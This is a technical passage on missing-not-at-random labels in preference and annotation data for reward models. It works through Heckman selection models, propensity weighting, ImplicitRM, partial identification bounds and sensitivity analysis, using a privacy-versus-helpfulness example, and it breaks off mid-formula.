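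Positivity can also fail for only one kind of judgement. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies chatbots that treat copying an answer as a sign of approval. Users copy only answers they like, so a dislike is never recorded. They also don't copy every answer they like, so an uncopied answer is as ambiguous as a blank in a norm dataset.

A reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness still moves towards a privacy weight of zero, because the developer treats those judgements as judgements of overall value. An analyst who treated overall value as a separate, unlabelled variable would have no estimate of the privacy weight.

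### Why designers leave a column out

MNAR can apply to a missing column, but at the level of whole dimensions rather than individual values. Let D_j be 1 if the annotation scheme includes dimension j. If designers drop dimensions that people find hard to judge, disagree about or consider minor, D_j depends on the judgements that the column would have contained.

Suppose there are 20 dimensions. Annotators would agree with each other 90% of the time on ten of them and 60% of the time on the other ten. The designers prefer clean data, so they include eight of the first ten and two of the others in the scheme. Agreement then averages 84% on the included dimensions and would average 66% on the omitted ones. Someone who took the scheme as a fair sample of human values would overestimate how much people agree.

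The direction of the error depends on why the designers left a dimension out. A weight near zero is a reasonable guess if they rightly expected the dimension to matter little, but it may suit almost nobody if they omitted it because people disagree strongly about it. The reasons can also be on record. For example, a team might collect privacy ratings for 500 answers in a pilot, find that they hardly vary, and drop the question. If the team kept the pilot data, the later ratings would be missing at random, because the decision to omit them depended only on ratings the team has.

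A larger dataset doesn't help with any of this, because a million answers labelled under one scheme still reflect only one set of choices about what to include.

### What the recorded data cannot test

An analyst cannot tell from the 60 flags and 940 blanks whether annotators overlooked mild breaches, because all four explanations in the table predict 45 flags for severe breaches, 15 for mild ones and 940 blanks.

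| Explanation | Severe | Mild | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators flag 90% of severe and 10% of mild breaches | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| Annotators flag every breach | 45 | 15 | 940 |
| Annotators flag 30% of breaches of either kind | 150 | 50 | 800 |
| The file contains 6% of all judgements, whatever they are | 750 | 250 | 0 |

With a million answers, every number would be a thousand times larger and the four explanations would still fit equally well. The last one, in which judgements are missing completely at random, is absurd because it implies that every answer breaches privacy. But we can reject it only because we know from outside the file that chatbots don't breach privacy in every answer.

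Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that for any MNAR model fitted to a dataset, there is a MAR model that fits the data exactly as well. The two models make different predictions about the missing judgements, and nobody can check those predictions.

Data can still rule out some explanations for missing values. If the answers with a privacy rating are noticeably more helpful than those without one, the ratings aren't missing completely at random. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) develops tests for several detailed models of how values go missing, including some MNAR models, but describes others that no data can test.

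*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) questions whether the three classes are useful. An analyst needs a model of what causes the gaps to place a problem in one of the classes, and can use that model directly to find out what is recoverable. This is a fair criticism, but annotation is an easier case than most because a developer can read the form and the instructions, so at least one cause of the gaps is documented.

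### Evidence that people record selectively

Annotators for *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) read about 3,000 consumer complaints and could either assign each to one of six categories, such as mortgages or debt collection, or decline to answer. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analysed 2,999 of these complaints, each shown to ten people, in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026). Individual annotators answered between 75% and 97% of the time.

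Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan measured difficulty by predictive entropy, which is high when a trained classifier spreads its probability over several categories. Annotators responded to 97.2% of the easiest tenth of complaints and 82.7% of the hardest tenth. Complaints in the hardest tenth were about six times as likely to go without a label as those in the easiest tenth.

These figures show that the labels aren't missing completely at random, but they don't show that the labels are MNAR. The classifier calculates entropy from the text, which the analyst also has, so if people skip complaints because the wording is confusing, the labels are missing at random. To establish MNAR, researchers would have to show that people skip some categories more than others even when the text is equally confusing. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that this doesn't happen. The complaints' categories are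 known, so researchers could check, for example, whether annotators skip mortgage complaints more often than equally confusing debt collection complaints.

Even if the labels are missing at random, the gaps are not ignorable in Rubin's full sense, because the uncertainty that the classifier estimates also affects who responds. A skipped complaint is therefore weak evidence that the complaint is ambiguous. Using that evidence to choose which complaints to ask about reduced error by at most about a tenth of a percentage point compared with a similar method.

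Stronger evidence comes from an older study, *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012), which looked at users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio in 2006. Listeners could rate songs from one to five stars whenever they liked. The researchers asked 5,400 of them about their habits and had each rate ten songs chosen at random.

Nearly 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The random sample contained far fewer four- and five-star ratings than the listeners' own choices did. Marlin and colleagues compared the two to estimate how likely a rating with a given number of stars was to appear in the database.

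| Rating | Chance of appearing |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

If listeners' true opinions were spread evenly over the five ratings, two thirds of the ratings in such a database would be five stars.

Listeners' reluctance to rate songs they disliked can't be the whole explanation, because 78% said they rated songs they hated "very often". LaunchCast let people influence which songs it played, so they probably rarely heard songs they hated. Preference datasets can miss objections in the same way, because annotators can't object to an answer the model never writes.

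Marlin and colleagues caution that the difference between the two samples isn't conclusive, because a richer model might explain the missing ratings from the observed ones, but they find it compelling in combination with the survey. Their prediction test adds to the evidence. When predicting the randomly chosen ratings, a model that assumed MAR was off by 1.21 stars on average, compared with 0.71 for a model that used the estimated chances in the table.

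The second model needed the random sample. When it had to learn the chances largely from the ratings that listeners chose to give, it did much worse and tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as two stars. We would expect this if the ratings listeners chose to give fit many explanations equally well. Marlin and colleagues had estimated the chances in the table with the help of just 400 listeners who each rated ten random songs.

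Paid annotators usually judge whatever they receive, so selection this strong is unlikely in most preference datasets. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot are a much closer match, because users decide both what to ask and whether to react.

### What preference learning has to assume

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list the assumptions under which a reward model can predict preferences about answers that nobody has compared. They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, in the medical sense, and the person's choice as its outcome. Preferences about all other pairs are then missing outcomes.

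1. Consistency: the choice in the dataset is the one that the person would make when shown that prompt and those answers.
2. Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded affects both which texts people see and how they judge them.
3. Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.
4. Latent sufficiency: a limited set of features, such as accuracy or tone, captures everything in the texts that affects people's preferences.
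5. Latent positivity: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

Positivity cannot be achieved for whole texts, because almost all possible letters about the flatmate will never appear in any dataset. The last two assumptions replace it with a more attainable requirement on features. If discretion and helpfulness are among the features, the dataset needs letters with every combination of the two, and what is learned from those letters can then be applied to new ones with the same features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary.

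Unconfoundedness often fails when people write their own prompts. In one example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A model trained without information about who the experts are may learn to favour jargon for everyone.

None of the five assumptions concerns the question annotators are asked, so a dataset of helpfulness judgements could satisfy them all. If the assumptions hold, the rows of the dataset are adequate, but the developer still has to choose the right question.

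One of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments uses HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so each prompt has only one of the two judgements. The kind of prompt determines which judgement is missing, and the prompt is in the dataset, so the judgements are missing at random. But harmlessness judgements on ordinary requests have no chance of appearing, so positivity fails.

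Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model using a version of the dataset with artificial labels for the missing combinations. When the training data left out these combinations, as the original dataset did, all three models scored just under 55% on them, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of these combinations. A model designed to ignore the kind of prompt did best when few such examples were available, but it couldn't make up for having none. The test labels were artificial, so the exact scores may not carry over to human judgements.

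In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) suggest modelling missing data explicitly in preference datasets, and using sensitivity analysis and partial identification. They warn that hidden influences on preference data are especially troublesome when annotations are missing not at random (MNAR). They also note that adding judgements from an automated judge that favours long answers makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

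Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test these methods on annotations. A natural next step for a partly filled column, such as the privacy flags, is to model how annotators decide what to flag. If nobody filled in the column, there is no data to fit such a model until someone asks at least a few people about privacy. Before then, a developer can still calculate how much the missing answers could matter.

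## Selection models for labels that were never given

Suppose an annotation form has an optional box where annotators can rate how much a letter's disclosures worry them. They fill it in for 30% of letters and leave it empty for the rest. Worried annotators probably fill it in more often, so the average recorded rating is likely to be too high. A selection model tries to correct this by jointly modeling how much each letter worries annotators and what makes them record a rating.

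The best-known version comes from economics. Heckman (1979) applied it to women's labour supply in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*. Researchers see a woman's wage only if she has a job. If women who could earn more are more likely to work, the wages in the data overstate what women in general could earn.

### Two equations with related errors

The first equation describes whether an annotator comments:

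d = γ·z + u, with a comment whenever d > 0.

Here z holds the features that affect commenting, such as the layout of the form and the seriousness of the disclosure. The error u covers everything else, such as how talkative the annotator is. The second equation describes the rating that the annotator would give:

y = β·x + σε.

The features x affect concern, and ε covers the other influences on it. Both errors are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is positive, annotators who are more worried than x predicts also comment more often than z predicts, so the ratings are missing not at random.

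The average rating among the letters with a comment is then

E[y | comment] = β·x + ρσλ, with λ = φ(γ·z)/Φ(γ·z).

Φ(γ·z) is the probability of a comment, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the same point. Dividing φ by Φ gives λ, the inverse Mills ratio, which is the average of u among people who comment. λ is 1.16 if people comment on 30% of letters, 0.64 at 60% and 0.20 at 90%, so the bias is largest when comments are rare.

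Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, set out the correction in two steps.

1. Fit a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the bell curve, to all the letters, with or without a comment. This estimates γ and therefore λ for each letter.
2. Using only the letters with a comment, regress the ratings on x and λ. The coefficient of λ estimates ρσ, and the coefficients of x estimate β without the selection bias.

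The "specification error" in Heckman's title is the omission of λ from the second step. This is omitted-variable bias, the same error that lets disclosure serve as a proxy for helpfulness in a reward model. Step 1 also needs the letters without comments. If a developer has thrown those away, nobody can work out from the file how often people comment.

### Two wrong averages

Suppose the true average concern is 2, on a scale where 0 means no concern, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If annotators comment on 30% of letters, λ is 0.348/0.3 = 1.16, so the volunteered ratings are too high by 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 standard deviations and average 2.58. The ratings that annotators didn't give would average 1.75, which is lower than 2 but well above zero.

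Now suppose that the developer codes every blank as zero. The average falls to 0.3 × 2.58 = 0.77, which understates concern by 1.23. In this example, taking the comments at face value is the smaller mistake. (If the true average were below about 0.25, coding blanks as zero would overstate it instead.)

Selection can also distort the weights that a model learns. Suppose that serious disclosures cause an average concern of 3 and minor ones 2, and that people comment on 60% of the serious ones and 30% of the minor ones. The volunteered ratings average 3.32 and 2.58. They differ by 0.74 instead of the true 1, because only unusually worried people comment on minor disclosures.

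An analyst who sees only the average of 2.58 can't correct it, because it could come from an average concern of 2 with strong selection or from 2.58 with none. But suppose that the developer gave half the annotators, chosen at random, a second form with a more prominent box, and that they commented on 60% of letters. Their ratings would average 2.32. The analyst then has two equations, where μ is the true average:

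2.58 = μ + 1.16·ρσ and 2.32 = μ + 0.64·ρσ.

The solution is ρσ = 0.5 and μ = 2.

### The exclusion restriction

The second form helps only if it changes how often people comment without changing how worried they are. Economists call this requirement the exclusion restriction. In *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization*, Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022) call a variable that meets it an instrument for selection. They point out that a researcher can test whether the instrument affects which judgements are recorded, but not whether it is unrelated to the missing ones.

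Without an instrument, the model relies on the exact shape of the bell curve. As the comment rate rises from 30% to 50% to 70%, λ falls from 1.16 to 0.80 to 0.50, almost linearly in γ·z. If the same features determine both commenting and concern, the second regression can hardly separate the effect of λ from the effect of x. Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which ordinary regression on the biased sample did better than Heckman-style methods that lacked a valid exclusion restriction.

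The instrument must also have a large effect on the comment rate. With 1,000 letters per form, the standard error of the corrected average in the example is about 0.11. If the second form had raised the comment rate only from 30% to 35%, the standard error would be about 0.8, and the correction would be nearly useless.

A developer could randomise several things that ought to affect commenting. Each of them could also affect judgement.

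| What to randomise | Why it should change commenting | How it could change the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about privacy or an empty box | People tend to answer what someone asks them | The question may suggest that the letter has a problem |
| A small bonus for each comment | Writing takes effort | People may invent concerns to earn it |
| The letter's place in the queue | Tired people write less | Tired people also read less |
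| Work by phone or by laptop | Typing on a phone is slow | A small screen may hide the end of the letter |

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) came close to testing the first and third of these in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to one of five forms for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Depending on the form, the share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and that of offensive language labels from 51.6% to 59.0%.

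The lowest figures for both labels came from a form that showed all the options on one screen. That form may have changed only what people recorded, because someone who has ticked "offensive" may not bother to tick "hate speech" as well. The other four forms asked about each label separately, so annotators had to answer for both, and the hate speech figure still ranged from 28.2% to 33.5%. On two of these forms, annotators went through all their tweets for one label and then again for the other. Each label was less common when it came second, perhaps because people were tired. The order of questions would therefore be a poor instrument, since it affects which answers people give.

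Small violations can cause large errors. If the second form in the privacy example also raised people's worry by 0.1, the corrected average would be about 2.2, which is too high by more than 0.2. If it raised their worry by 0.26, the two volunteered averages would be equal, so the model would detect no selection and its estimate would be 2.58.

Using language models as annotators and randomising their prompts doesn't avoid the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Most models were consistent on repeats of the same design, but their labels changed between designs. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points on average and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1.0. Presenting tweets in batches of six raised the share labelled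 hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. The standard deviation across designs was about 5.7 points, compared with about 3 points across the five forms that human annotators used, although the two sets of designs differed.

### When the judgement is a yes or a no

Most preference data consist of choices instead of ratings, and Heckman's second step doesn't carry over well to choices. The step adds the average error among recorded cases to the regression, which removes the bias in a linear model but not in a choice model, because the probability of a choice depends nonlinearly on the error.

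Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, measured the damage by simulating 500 samples of 1,000 people. They recorded a yes-or-no response for about 64% of the people and set the correlation between the errors at 0.6.

| Quantity | True value | No correction | Two-step correction | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.00 | −0.79 | −1.08 | −1.00 |
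| Weight on the feature | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The two-step method improved the intercept, which sets the overall rate of "yes", but made the error in the weight about three times as large. The larger error matters more for a reward model, which depends on the weights. Joint estimation fits both equations at once by finding the values that make the whole file, including the blanks, most probable. On privacy, each letter would have one of three outcomes: no comment, a comment that objects, or a comment that finds no problem.

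Joint estimation did well on average, but Freedman and Sekhon warn that standard software often stops before it finds the best values, especially when the features have small effects. They also prove that if the features affect neither the recording nor the response, the data can't determine the correlation or the intercept. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) adapts the two-step approach to search results, first estimating whether a user saw a document and then whether the user clicked it. A click is a yes-or-no outcome, so the same caution applies.

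### Weighting the rare judgements

Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't require a bell curve or an instrument. It requires the propensity P_i, which is the chance that judgement i enters the file. The estimated average over all N items is

(1/N) Σ U_i / P_i,

where the sum runs over the recorded judgements only. A judgement with a propensity of 0.1 appears one time in ten and counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts once.

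In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, annotators flagged 45 of the 50 severe privacy breaches and 15 of the 150 mild ones. Weighting gives 45/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 200 breaches, which is correct. But each mild flag counts as ten breaches, so the estimate varies a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of about 37.

If annotators flagged only 1% of mild breaches, each mild flag would count as 100 mild breaches. There would be a 22% chance of no mild flags, which would give an estimate of about 50. One flag would make the estimate about 150, and two would make it about 250. If annotators never flagged mild breaches, the estimate would always be about 50, however many mild breaches there were. The analyst would get no warning, because the formula divides only by the propensities of judgements in the file and so would never divide by zero.

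Developers can reduce the noise by capping the largest weights or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, though this adds some bias. They can also have a model predict every judgement and use weighting only to correct the model's errors. Such methods are called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, they give the right answer if either the predictions or the propensities are right. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of the model that wrote the dataset. The method also caps the weights, and it still requires that the old model could have written any answer the new one might give.

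The propensities in the breach example depend on severity, which the file doesn't record for unflagged answers. One way to find them is Bayes' rule:

P(flag | mild) = P(mild | flag) · P(flag) / P(mild) = 0.25 × 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.1.

The first two numbers come from the file. The third, the share of all answers with a mild breach, has to come from a random sample in which people judge every answer. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that such samples are costly and small. The alternative is to predict propensities from observed features, which works only if the judgements are missing at random given those features.

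### From song ratings to copied answers

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this kind of weighting to recommender systems. To show how badly an ordinary accuracy test can mislead, they constructed two sets of film rating predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to some films that users would give one, and the second gave five stars to films that users would give four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, and weighting recovered these figures. Without weighting, the errors on the recorded ratings appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked about 16 times better, because users seldom rate films they dislike.

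They then trained models on real ratings. They used the LaunchCast song ratings that Marlin and colleagues had studied, and estimated propensities with Bayes' rule from 5% of the randomly assigned ratings, about 2,700. Weighting reduced the average error on the other random ratings from 1.15 stars to 0.81. They also had 290 crowd workers shop for a coat online, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. Here they predicted propensities from features such as age, gender and type of coat, and the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. Selection may have been milder among the coats, or the features may have explained little of it.

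Chatbot users give implicit feedback when they copy an answer or click on it. *CausalRM*, a method from 2026, reweights this feedback using propensities, the estimated probabilities that users give feedback, because users respond more often to answers they feel strongly about. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes ImplicitRM for data in which copying an answer indicates approval but not copying it is ambiguous.

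ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability q that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability c that the user acts on that opinion. An answer is copied only if the user likes it and acts on that opinion, so the probability of a copy is c·q. An uncopied answer may have been liked without action, disliked with action, or disliked without action. The probabilities of these three cases follow from q and c as they do for a blank tag in a norm dataset, except that c can differ between answers.

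The researchers tested the method on three preference datasets with known labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers read as dislikes | Inverse-propensity weighting | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
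| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting helped little because it still treated uncopied answers as dislikes. Both parts of ImplicitRM seem to matter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell to 0.68 when the researchers removed the "liked without action" group, and to 0.65 when they stopped the second network from learning. They also used the reward models to train chatbots for safety. On one set of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 93% of the time after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% when the reward model had treated uncopied answers as dislikes.

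In these experiments, the researchers used the known labels to simulate which answers users copied, and they made the chance of copying depend on whether an answer was good. In their motivating example, however, users often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, whatever they think of it. The results therefore don't show how well the method handles differences between topics.

Even in principle, the data also can't separate c from q, because the rate at which people copy answers of a given kind is the product c·q. A product of 0.2 fits q = 0.8 and c = 0.25 as well as it fits q = 0.25 and c = 0.8. ImplicitRM's training objective treats the two networks alike, so swapping their outputs wouldn't change the fit. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the group probabilities are already correct. In practice, separating liking from acting has to depend on something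 other than the copies, such as the language model's features or the way training starts. Randomly varying how prominent the copy button is could help, if it didn't also affect how much people like the answers.

Even a perfect correction would recover only what users like. Someone who copies the flatmate's reference because it is persuasive gives evidence about h. c·q contains information about p only if users sometimes decline to copy a letter because it is indiscreet.

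### Describing the silent group directly

Pattern-mixture models address the same problem by describing recorded and unrecorded judgements separately and then combining them, whereas a selection model starts with everyone's judgements and adds the chance of recording each one. If the people who stayed silent are less worried by δ on average, overall concern in the 30% example is 2.58 − 0.7δ, which is 2.58 if δ is 0 and 2 if δ is 0.83. An assumption about δ is easier to discuss than one about a correlation between errors, because anyone can have a view on how much less worried the silent annotators are. One form provides no evidence about δ, but an instrument can provide some. Gkatzionis and colleagues describe a method by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth that assumes δ is the same for every value of the instrument. Applied to the two forms above, it gives δ = 0.86 and an average of 1.98, very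 close to the true 2. The method doesn't use the bell curve, but it still needs the exclusion restriction.

### A rare label and an absent one

When annotators mention a value occasionally, selection models can recover its average importance and, with enough data, its weight, but not the judgement behind a particular missing label. They also require positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. If people never comment on minor disclosures, the model has to extrapolate from serious ones.

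Asking people for labels usually takes less data than modelling the missing ones. If the developer required a privacy rating for 100 randomly chosen letters, the standard error of the average would be 0.10. The two-form correction needed 2,000 letters and about 900 comments to do about as well, and it could still be wrong if the second form affected people's concern. Compulsory ratings could also test an instrument, since a difference between the two forms would show that the exclusion restriction fails. A compulsory question may itself make people more worried, but the answer may be closer to a considered judgement than a comment from someone who happened to notice the problem.

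If nobody has ever labelled the value, each method fails in a different way. In Heckman's model, λ grows without limit as the comment rate approaches zero, and the second step has no ratings to use. The weighted sum has no terms, so it equals zero, the same result as coding every blank as zero. In ImplicitRM, c = 0 explains the complete absence of copies for any q, so q cannot be estimated. A pattern-mixture model has no recorded average to subtract δ from. An analyst could borrow a propensity or a value of δ from another column, such as accuracy, but would still need some judgements about privacy to apply it to.

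## How much an unlabelled value could change the conclusion

A selection model corrects for missing labels by producing a single estimate that depends on an untestable assumption. A more cautious approach is to work out every answer consistent with the data. Economists call this partial identification, because the data and assumptions narrow a quantity only to a range. Sensitivity analysis varies an untestable assumption and records how much the conclusion changes.

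### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot is more discreet than an old one. Annotators compare letters from the two, and 70% of the comparisons carry a privacy judgement. Of those judgements, 60% favour the new chatbot. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, treats such gaps with the law of total probability, which here gives

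true share = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × m = 0.42 + 0.3m,

where m is the share of the missing judgements that would have favoured the new chatbot. Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between 42% and 72%. With no privacy judgements at all, it lies between 0 and 100%.

The range is as wide as the share of missing judgements. With 1,000 comparisons, chance typically moves each end by about 1.5 percentage points. A million comparisons would cut that to 0.05 points, but the ends would still be 30 points apart. Manski therefore distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as data accumulate, from identification problems, which better data can reduce but more of the same data can't.

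Applied to the file in which annotators flagged 60 breaches in 1,000 answers and left 940 blank, the same method gives a breach rate between 6% and 100% if every flag is correct. The four explanations that fitted the file equally well implied rates of 6%, 20%, 20% and 100%, which include both ends of that range.

### Narrowing the range

Further assumptions about m narrow the range, but someone has to defend each of them.

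| Assumption about the missing judgements | True share | Who could defend it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% to 72% | No defence needed |
| They favour the new chatbot no more often than the recorded ones do | 42% to 60% | The annotation team, if it knows why people skipped the question |
| Their share is within 20 points of the recorded share | 54% to 66% | Someone who has followed up skipped answers to a similar question |
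| Both of the above | 54% to 60% | Both |
| Their share equals the recorded share | 60% | Whoever chose which comparisons got the question, if the choice was random and everyone answered |

Manski calls this tradeoff the Law of Decreasing Credibility, because a conclusion becomes less believable as the researcher assumes more. The last row assumes that the judgements are missing at random. Manski considers this rarely credible for observational data, and says that scientists may agree on it only for ideal randomised experiments. A developer can get close to that ideal by drawing comparisons at random and requiring a privacy judgement on each.

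A narrow range can still be wrong if it rests on a false assumption. Suppose the developer with 60 flags assumes that annotators notice at least half of all breaches. The developer would then calculate a breach rate between 6% and 12%. But annotators in that example had flagged only 30% of breaches, so the true rate was 20%.

The developer often cares more about a decision that depends on the share than about the exact share. A tipping-point analysis finds how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse that decision. If the developer will switch to the new chatbot as long as most judgements favour it, the decision changes only if m is below (0.50 − 0.42)/0.3, or about 27%. Someone who objects to the switch would have to explain why the new chatbot wins 60% of the recorded judgements but less than 27% of the missing ones.

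### The weight at which A and B change places

A tipping point is still available when nobody has labelled privacy, provided that someone can say how much the answers differ in it. The reward model trained on helpfulness alone ranked the indiscreet letter A (h = 1.0, p = −3) above the plainer letter B (h = 0.9, p = 0). With a weight of 2 on helpfulness and an unknown weight b on privacy, A's lead is

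2 × (1.0 − 0.9) + b × (−3 − 0) = 0.2 − 3b.

The ranking flips when b exceeds 0.067, one thirtieth of the weight on helpfulness. To keep A on top, the developer would have to argue that revealing the flatmate's debts and depression matters less than a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness, a claim that is much easier to discuss than a value of b.

It is also safer to report, because the units of p are arbitrary. If the developer measured p on a scale with twice as many points, the gap between the same letters would be 6 and the tipping weight would halve.

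Other rankings are harder to reverse. If one letter leads another by 0.6 in helpfulness and trails it by 0.5 in privacy, the tipping weight is 2 × 0.6/0.5 = 2.4, so the ranking stays the same even if privacy matters slightly more per unit than helpfulness.

### Running the test on a whole dataset

A developer can repeat the calculation for every pair in a dataset.

1. Score each answer with the current reward model and take the difference within each pair.
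2. Give each answer a privacy score. A language model could do this, with people checking a sample.
3. For a series of values of b, add b times the privacy difference to the score difference. If the model already gives privacy some weight, b is the extra weight.
4. Report the share of rankings that flip at each value of b.

The table shows results for two imaginary datasets. In both, helpfulness has a weight of 2, and differences in helpfulness follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the first dataset, differences in privacy follow the same curve and are independent of the differences in helpfulness. In the second, only 4% of pairs differ in privacy, but each of those pairs differs by 3, as A and B do.

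| Weight on privacy | Privacy always varies: rankings that flip | Privacy rarely varies: all rankings that flip | Privacy rarely varies: flips among the 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.25 | 4.0% | 0.6% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 1.7% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 2.0% | 49.9% |

The overall share can be misleading. In the second dataset, a privacy weight of 1 changes fewer than 2% of all rankings, but 43% of those in which anyone's privacy is at stake. A useful report would give both figures and repeat the test on answers written by the trained chatbot, since training can make letters like A much more common.

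### Limits on selective recording

When a column is partly filled, a developer can limit how strongly the judgements affect which of them people record. The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a limit of this kind in 2006 for studies of medical treatments, where doctors may choose treatments for reasons missing from the data. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, set it out in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If the event is that an annotator records a privacy judgement, the limit is

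1/Λ ≤ odds(recorded | X, U) / odds(recorded | X) ≤ Λ.

X is what the file contains about the item and the annotator, and U is everything relevant that the file lacks, including the judgement itself. If Λ is 1, knowing the judgement would not help to predict whether someone recorded it, so the judgements are missing at random. If Λ is 2, knowing the judgement could at most double or halve the odds that someone recorded it.

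In the comparison of two chatbots, the overall odds that annotators record a judgement are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With Λ = 2 and no other information, the odds for either kind of judgement lie between 1.17 and 4.67, so annotators record between 54% and 82% of each kind. Recorded judgements favouring the new chatbot make up 42% of all comparisons, so its true share is at least 0.42/0.82, or 51%. Recorded judgements favouring the old one make up 28%, so the old one's share is at least 34% and the new one's is at most 66%.

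| Λ | True share for the new chatbot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 54% to 64% |
| 2 | 51% to 66% |
| 3 | 48% to 68% |
| No limit | 42% to 72% |

The new chatbot keeps its majority until Λ reaches 2.25. At that value, annotators could be recording 84% of the judgements that favour it and only 56% of those that favour the old one.

Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model directly compares two items that look the same in the file but differ in something hidden. It assumes that the ratio between their odds of being recorded is at most Γ. Recording rates of 84% and 56% correspond to odds of 5.25 and 1.27, so the same tipping point is about 4.1 on Rosenbaum's scale. A limit of 3 is therefore a stricter assumption in Rosenbaum's model than in Tan's.

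According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose Λ from their prior beliefs, though credible bounds from another method can help to calibrate it. For annotations, a labelled value such as accuracy could serve as a benchmark. If accuracy ratings were also optional, the developer could require them on a random sample and see how much the odds of a voluntary rating had depended on the judgement. Suppose the judgement changed those odds by a factor of at most 1.5. Applying the same limit to privacy gives a range of 54% to 64%, but only if people record privacy judgements no more selectively than accuracy judgements.

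Chernozhukov and colleagues object that Λ limits the worst case, whereas the size of the error depends on averages. If a handful of breaches are so shocking that every annotator reports them, the odds of recording those cases are infinite and no finite Λ is correct, even if selection barely affects the rest of the file. The method also doesn't work for a column that nobody could fill in, because the odds of recording each judgement are then zero and their ratio is undefined.

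### Limits on explanatory power

The alternative that Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer builds on Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, who limit how much variation an omitted variable could explain. Suppose that people rate letters on their overall value, following 2h + p plus some noise, and a developer uses linear regression to predict the ratings from helpfulness alone. The error in the weight on helpfulness is

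|bias| = √(R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) · S.

Helpfulness leaves some of the variation in ratings unexplained, and R²_Y is the share of that remainder that privacy would explain. R²_D is the share of the variation in helpfulness that privacy would explain. S is the standard deviation of the part of the ratings that helpfulness doesn't explain, divided by the standard deviation of helpfulness. The developer can calculate S from the file. If the file has other labelled values, the developer accounts for those first.

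Suppose helpfulness (h), privacy (p) and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and h and p have a correlation of −0.4. Then R²_Y is 0.46, R²_D is 0.16 and S is 1.36, so the bias is 0.4, and the regression gives helpfulness a weight of 1.6 instead of the correct 2. A developer who knew only that privacy explains at most half of the leftover variance in ratings and a fifth of the variance in helpfulness would calculate a maximum bias of 0.48, which puts the correct weight between 1.12 and 2.08.

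Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the tipping point in one number, the robustness value:

RV = ½ · (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²),

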